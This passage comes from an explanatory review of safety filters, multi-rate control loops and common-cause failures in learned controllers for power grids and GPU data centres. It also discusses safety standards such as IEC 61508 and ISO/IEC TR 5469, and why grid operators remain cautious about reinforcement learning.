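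The shield also failed to enforce its limit. With the plain policy, the average peak loading was 1.14, even though Malik describes safety as a hard rule that holds whatever the policy does. A likely reason is that the shield can only veto actions. If an outage has already overloaded a line, replacing a bad action with no action leaves the line overloaded. A one-step check can also approve an action that makes an overload unavoidable two steps later.

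On the large grid, which the policies had not seen in training, every version survived all 200 steps. The full design had a peak of 0.87, hardly better than the plain policy's 0.88, and needed 12.4 vetoes. The shield did help the planner, lowering its peak from 0.98 to 0.87. Malik concludes that both parts are essential, but the large-grid results don't support this, since the plain policy did almost as well with neither. The paper is also an unfinished draft that gives two different loading thresholds for the shield and still contains instructions to insert the figures.

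### From 200 times a second to once an hour

Malik's planner and shield both act at every step, so that study mostly tests how tasks are divided between layers. In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) built a controller whose loops run at different speeds. It adjusts the power of the graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre, so that a grid operator can have the data centre cut its demand when a power station fails.

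One loop runs 200 times a second and holds each GPU at its power target. Another runs once a second, predicts the load on each host computer and divides the available power among its GPUs. The slowest runs once an hour and decides how heavily to use the whole cluster and how much power to offer as a reserve.

Each loop has plenty of time to settle before the next one acts. When the power target dropped from 280 to 200 watts, the fastest loop typically settled in 18 to 29 milliseconds, a small fraction of the one second between updates from the loop above it. With two steady workloads, the two faster loops together followed a changing power target with errors of about 2%. With a workload that switched between computing and idling every two seconds, the error was 11%, because the predictor runs only once a second, which is too slow to follow such jumps.

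Constantinescu and Atienza treat their 5% threshold as a diagnostic and don't count the 11% error as a failure. But an hourly planner that relied on the 5% figure would still be wrong. In their worked example, a 10-megawatt cluster has promised the grid a 2-megawatt reserve. If errors of 11% didn't average out across the cluster, they would total 1.1 megawatts, more than half the reserve.

In an emergency, a small program on its own processor core bypasses all three loops' decisions. It receives the grid operator's signal, looks up the new power limit in a table prepared in advance, and sends it straight to the GPUs. In 90 trials on three GPUs, the median response took about 97 milliseconds and the slowest took 101. The strictest Nordic reserve allows 700 milliseconds. Without the bypass, the median was similar, but the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds because the ordinary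 software sometimes paused. The bypass removes these rare delays, which matter because a guaranteed response time must cover the slowest responses too.

A formal proof shows that the emergency program finishes within 20 milliseconds, provided the operating system runs it at its assigned priority. No such proof covers the three loops together, and the hourly loop has run only in simulation. GridPilot also contains no learned policies. Its fastest loop is a PID controller, a standard rule that reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The one-second loop fits a linear regression to recent loads, and the hourly loop compares 24 combinations of settings. GridPilot is good evidence for running loops at different speeds and keeping an independent emergency path, but learned policies would add problems, such as unpredictable behavior on unfamiliar workloads.

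### How close is a joint proof?

Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, prove results about tracking, filtering and online adaptation for the same design. As in the earlier method of Fisher and colleagues, a filter makes a simulated ideal copy of the plant safe, and an adaptive controller steers the real plant towards the copy. Let r be the reference command that the filter sends to the copy, and d the gap between the plant's state x_p and the copy's state x_m. The filter chooses r so that

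dh(x_m)/dt ≥ −αh(x_m) + (αL₁ + L₂‖A‖)·‖d‖ + L₂‖B‖Λ·(Θ₁‖x_p‖ + Θ₂‖r‖).

The terms after −αh(x_m) are a buffer. The constants L₁ and L₂ limit how much the gap can affect the margin and its rate of change. A describes how the copy moves without a command, and B describes how commands enter the plant. Λ, Θ₁ and Θ₂ are known bounds on the plant's unknown gain and on the errors in the adaptive controller's estimates.

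The part of the buffer that contains d vanishes as the plant catches up with the copy. The rest remains because its bounds are fixed, so the filter can stay conservative even when tracking is perfect. This remaining part also grows with the size of the reference command, so the filter has to solve a second-order cone program, a convex problem somewhat harder than a QP.

In a simulation, a quadrotor had to fly around a sphere, with errors in its equations of motion and the strength of its motors. It hit the sphere when it used an ordinary filter or a filter on the copy that had no buffer. Two adaptive barrier filters avoided the sphere but made the quadrotor swing back and forth. Autenrieb and colleagues explain that the adaptive controller was trying to follow the original command while the adaptive filter was changing it. Their own filter avoids this conflict by changing the reference before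 the controller tries to follow it, and the flight was safe and smoother.

One theorem shows that the gap d shrinks to zero for any bounded reference, and another shows that the plant never leaves the safe set. Together they come closer to a joint proof than anything available for ARCHER, GridPilot or Malik's grid controller, but they don't cover all three layers because the design has no learned policy. Stability here means only that the plant follows its reference, so if the filter stops the reference behind an obstacle, as it did with the robot and the disc, the plant will stop there too.

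The safety theorem also assumes that the plant's margin and the copy's margin change at the same rate whenever the gap between the plant and the copy is constant, which suits flat limits better than curved ones. The assumption holds on the feeder, where the margin is 0.05 − e. But if a quadrotor follows one metre behind its copy at the same velocity, the copy passes the sphere first and starts moving away while the quadrotor is still approaching. The two margins then change at different rates even though the gap is constant, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the simulated flight.

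## Can all the layers fail at once?

The argument for several layers is that a hazard has to get past all of them to do harm. Suppose the stability proof, the filter and the tuning process each miss one hazard in 100. If they miss hazards independently, the probability that all three miss a given hazard is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that in one case in 1,000, a single fault disables all three, such as an error in a plant model that they share. The probability that nothing stops the hazard is then

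0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

which is about a thousand times as high. A fourth layer that relies on the same model would hardly change this figure, because it would reduce only the part that was already one in a million.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event or fault that makes several protections fail. Nuclear engineers were the first to study the problem closely, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling it to a reactor safety study of 1975. The usual model today has a single parameter, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute its popularity to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, which includes it. If each of n protections fails with probability q, and a shared cause disables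 them all, then

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.01 and three layers, a β of 10% gives the example's total of one in 1,000. Reducing the total to even two in a million would require a β of about 0.01%.

Real values are much higher. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated β at between 11% and 20% for seven groups of valves, detectors and other safety equipment. The industry's data handbook had put it at 5% to 7%, and the range in IEC 61508 for field equipment ends at 10%, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given group, while others had far more than their share, so an average can be badly wrong for a particular site.

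These figures are for similar pieces of hardware, often with the same maker and maintenance crew. A neural network and a filter don't corrode together, so their β could be much lower, or much higher if both rely on the same wrong number. Hauge and colleagues note that earlier hardware values came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, and their own data suggest that those values were too optimistic. A guessed β for a network and a filter could be too optimistic as well.

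Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some conditions are hard for all of them. Suppose that on one day in 100, fast-moving clouds make each of three layers miss half of all hazards, and on other days each misses about 0.5%. Each layer then misses about one hazard in 100 on average. On the cloudy days, all three miss with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, so the overall probability is about one in 800. An engineer who tested each layer separately over a year would measure about one in 100 for each and could easily multiply the results to get one in a million. Only a test of all the layers together, with enough bad days in it, would show the higher rate.

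### One wrong number in two layers

Suppose the one-bus feeder runs the policy u = −8e behind a filter with a barrier rate of 1, and engineers designed both using a gain of 0.2. The policy is stable at that gain. The utility then reroutes the line, which raises the gain to 0.4. Each step now multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.4 × 8 = −2.2, so the voltage diverges.

A filter should catch this kind of mistake. At e = 0.03, the policy sends a command of −0.24. The filter predicts a deviation of 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.24 = −0.018, which is well within the limits, so it passes the command. The actual voltage deviation is 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.24 = −0.066, past the lower limit of −0.05.

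The filter also passes the next command because it predicts 0.040, but the voltage goes to 0.145. The filter then starts to cut commands, but each one still moves the voltage twice as far as predicted. The swings grow by 0.1 per step until the inverter reaches its maximum output.

Either the policy or the filter could have prevented the failure on its own. With the gentler policy u = −4e, the voltage would have gone from 0.03 to −0.018 and then settled, even with the mistaken filter. With the correct gain, the filter would have cut the first command to −0.2 and stopped the voltage at −0.05. The voltage would then have swung between its two limits without crossing them. A barrier rate of 0.5 would have given the same result even with the wrong gain.

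The tuning process can find the error after one step, but by then the bus has already crossed its limit. If the engineers limited the tuning to gains between 0.1 and 0.3, it still can't fully correct the model.

### What the layers have in common

The plant model is only one of the things that layers usually share. The table lists six of them for the feeder.

| Shared item | What it can disable | Independent measure |
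|---|---|---|
| Plant model | The stability proof and the filter, and the tuning if all its candidate models contain the error | A range for the gain that another team measures on the line, and a relay that stops growing voltage swings without using a model |
| Sensors and state estimate | All three layers | A second sensor of a different type with its own power supply |
| Actuators | All three layers, because every command goes through the same inverter | A different device, such as a transformer with adjustable taps or a switch that disconnects the solar panels |
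| Computer and clock | Every layer that runs on the same processor or uses the same clock | A watchdog timer with its own clock, which starts a fallback on separate hardware |
| Training data | The policy and any learned model, filter or certificate | A filter derived from physics, or data from another source |
| Stated limits | All three layers, without any error message | A hazard analysis by people outside the design team, and reports of incidents |

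A filter fed false measurements can approve unsafe commands. Adding a second, identical sensor may help less than engineers expect, because the same cause can disable both. Hauge and colleagues put β, the share of failures that have a common cause, at 15% for pressure, level, temperature and flow transmitters. On a feeder, readings from neighbouring buses are a better check, because a fault in one bus's sensor doesn't affect them.

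It is hard to keep the layers from sharing actuators. A backup controller for a car is useless if it relies on brakes that have failed, and the F-16's collision avoidance system needs working control surfaces. The proof that a backup can keep the plant safe therefore has to cover equipment failures, or the plant needs some other way to reach a safe state. On a feeder, the utility can disconnect the solar panels, but an aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching it off.

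Clock errors can have the same effect as model errors. If the feeder's control step stretches from one second to two, this is equivalent to doubling the gain, and the voltage again goes from 0.03 to −0.066. A watchdog timer on the same clock would also run slow, so it needs its own clock.

If the policy and the filter are both neural networks, gaps in the training data can undermine both. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), states that "What is not in the data cannot be learned." If the records contain no evening with a rerouted line, neither network can be trusted on one. The report lists ways to make redundant AI systems less alike, including different teams, training data, sensors and hardware, and notes that there are many ways to measure this diversity.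 Two networks from different teams may still fail on the same evenings, so engineers have to test for shared failures.

Wrong limits are the hardest of these errors to detect because every layer works as designed. TR 5469 gives the example of a machine that has to keep a minimum distance from its operator. If someone raises the machine's speed, the old distance is too short, although the sensor readings look the same as before. Similarly, the feeder's layers limit only the voltage, but reactive power adds to the current that heats the cables. A command that corrects the voltage could overload a cable, and a better voltage sensor or model would not prevent it.

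### What safety standards require

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. The most general standard is IEC 61508, whose main requirements are in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The wrong gain on the feeder is this kind of hazard, because every component worked as specified.

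Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, compared these standards with what filters can do. The central requirement is that engineers demonstrate that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. A good design isn't enough without evidence. Hess and colleagues write the risk from a hazard as a product of four factors:

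risk = R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C

- R_HB is how often the hazardous behaviour occurs.
- P_E|HB is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event.
- P_C|E is the probability that the system cannot control the event.
- P_S|C is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

Suppose the feeder's policy issues a badly wrong command ten times a year, and one time in ten this happens close to a voltage limit. The filter fails to control one such event in 100, and one uncontrolled event in 20 causes serious damage. The risk is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 serious accidents per year, or one every 2,000 years on average. The engineers then compare this with the acceptable level for their industry.

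A filter acts mainly on P_C|E, and a common cause can make the estimate of this term wrong. The formula requires the probability that the filter fails when the policy has already gone wrong, which may be very different from its failure rate in ordinary tests. If one critical event in ten comes from a wrong gain that also stops the filter from detecting the danger, and the filter fails in 1% of the others, P_C|E is about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The risk is then one serious accident in about 180 years.

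The standards also require a defined operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate safely. For the feeder, this could include a gain between 0.1 and 0.3, a maximum rate of change in sunshine, and a working voltage sensor. Hess and colleagues explain that the system must detect when it approaches or leaves this domain and then start a controlled fallback to a condition of minimal risk. A gain of 0.4 is outside the domain, so the requirement helps only if something on the feeder can detect the change before the next large command. Notice from the utility's switching system would do this better than any estimate from voltage readings, because it arrives before the error.

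Norway's petroleum regulations, which Hauge and colleagues quote, require "sufficient independence" between protections wherever safety depends on more than one. TR 5469 allows engineers to build a monitor with AI, but they must then consider how independent it is of the system it monitors.

TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role. A learned component belongs to usage level D if engineers have separated it from safety functions well enough to keep it from affecting them. Existing safety standards then apply, whatever kind of AI it is. A component that affects a safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often that function has to act, belongs to level C. The report gives no adequate set of requirements at level C for AI too opaque for any known safety method.

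To classify a learned policy behind a filter as level D, the designer would have to show that the filter works equally well however often it has to act. It isn't enough that the filter determines the final action, because a policy that keeps pushing the voltage towards its limit makes the filter act far more often, which is the report's example of level C.

ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469, their document on AI. TR 5469 mostly describes methods and risks. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 will set requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

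A third edition of IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for AI. IEC also plans to clarify the requirements on formal methods, which include mathematical proofs. Until these texts are final, an engineer certifying a learned controller has to work from the 2010 edition and TR 5469, which gives guidance rather than requirements.

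### Can a verified filter vouch for an unverified policy?

Relying on a verified filter is attractive because nobody can fully explain why a large network sends a particular command, and Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of tests. A filter can be small enough to verify, and one proof covers every command the policy could send within the operating domain. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, particularly where the required reliability is high, and TR 5469 names barrier functions as a way to keep an AI system within safe limits.

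Hess and colleagues argue that an ideal filter reduces P_C|E to zero. The whole product is then zero however often the policy misbehaves, which would justify leaving the policy unverified. But this requires accurate measurements, a certified safe set, and exact knowledge of the possible disturbances, states and commands. They acknowledge that real systems only approximate these conditions, so in practice a filter can lower P_C|E but not eliminate it.

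Once P_C|E is above zero, the risk depends again on how often the policy errs. In the feeder calculation, the policy sent ten badly wrong commands a year. If a new policy sends 10,000 and the other factors stay the same, the risk rises from one serious accident in 2,000 years to one every two years, even though the filter and its proof are unchanged. The safety argument must therefore include some limit on the policy's error rate, even if nobody verifies the network itself. The filter's log can supply much of the evidence for this limit, because it records every correction, though not the errors that the filter fails to recognise.

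The strongest objection is that the proof covers only the hazards in the filter's specification, and the filter doesn't find the ones that are missing. Hess and colleagues call an environment open if it can contain situations that nobody anticipated and that designers could never list completely. In traffic, these include unexpected pedestrians, erratic drivers, sudden changes in weather and broken infrastructure. If the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, the car's safe set includes the place where the pedestrian is standing, so the car can hit them even though the proof is valid.

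Under ISO 21448, developers address such gaps by repeatedly looking for new hazards and revising the specification. A filter doesn't replace this process, which can reduce the number of unknown situations but can't establish that none remain. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce certification work, which is plausible but unproven. They know of no measurements of how much testing a filter saves, and they warn that certifying the safe set may take as much effort as validating the original controller.

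The better engineers can describe the danger in advance, the more convincing the safety argument is. A feeder's voltage limits are a few numbers, the physics is well understood, and the utility usually knows when the line changes, so a verified filter can provide most of the evidence that voltage will stay within those limits in a stated domain. For a car in a city, the hard part is deciding which states are dangerous, and the filter can only apply that decision. In either case, the claim should name the hazard and the domain. Engineers can check the claim that "the filter prevents voltage violations for gains from 0.1 to 0.3", but "the filter makes the feeder safe" also covers overheated cables and every other hazard that nobody listed.

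### Why grid operators remain cautious

Papalia, Dawson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* that power producers profit from better controller performance, while grid operators have a duty to keep the grid reliable. Operators therefore plan for the worst case when they connect new equipment. Reinforcement learning for power systems has been studied widely but rarely deployed in the field.

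Verification is also difficult in practice. An operator may have to deal with thousands of small solar systems, batteries and chargers, and cannot analyse each controller individually. Manufacturers may refuse to disclose how their controllers work. Even a controller that is stable by itself can cause oscillations when it interacts with the grid or nearby inverters. Local operators often have few sensors and incomplete knowledge of their own networks, so they may be unable to supply the accurate model that a filter needs.

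Failures with a common cause make this caution more reasonable. Transmission operators check that the grid can survive the loss of any single component, such as a line or a generator. That check doesn't cover a wrong assumption in software shared by thousands of inverters, which could make them all malfunction at once.

The learning algorithms also have trouble with the task itself. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated control problems developed with the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO. Each run covers a month in five-minute steps, or more than 8,000 decisions, and a single substation can have over 65,000 possible configurations. Lines can fail without warning, and a long overload can cause permanent damage.

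Marchesini and colleagues found that adding simple rules from human operators, such as when to reconnect a line or do nothing, greatly improved every algorithm they tested. This suggests that the algorithms struggled to learn even routine practice on their own. They also want more realistic simulators before anyone deploys such methods. If engineers train a policy and test its filter in the same simulator, an error in that simulator can make both look safe.

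One form of protection avoids several of these problems. The operator calculates how much power a group of devices may safely inject or draw at each moment, and the company that manages the devices must stay within that range. The operator doesn't need to see the company's controller, and it can calculate the range with its own model and measurements, so an error in the company's model needn't affect both the controller and the range. Papalia and colleagues report that operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are studying such safeguards.

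Two open questions are how much information the two sides still have to exchange and how other services would be affected. For example, a battery may have to inject power quickly to support the grid's frequency when a power station fails. If the local voltage is already high, a filter that protects the neighbourhood could block that power.
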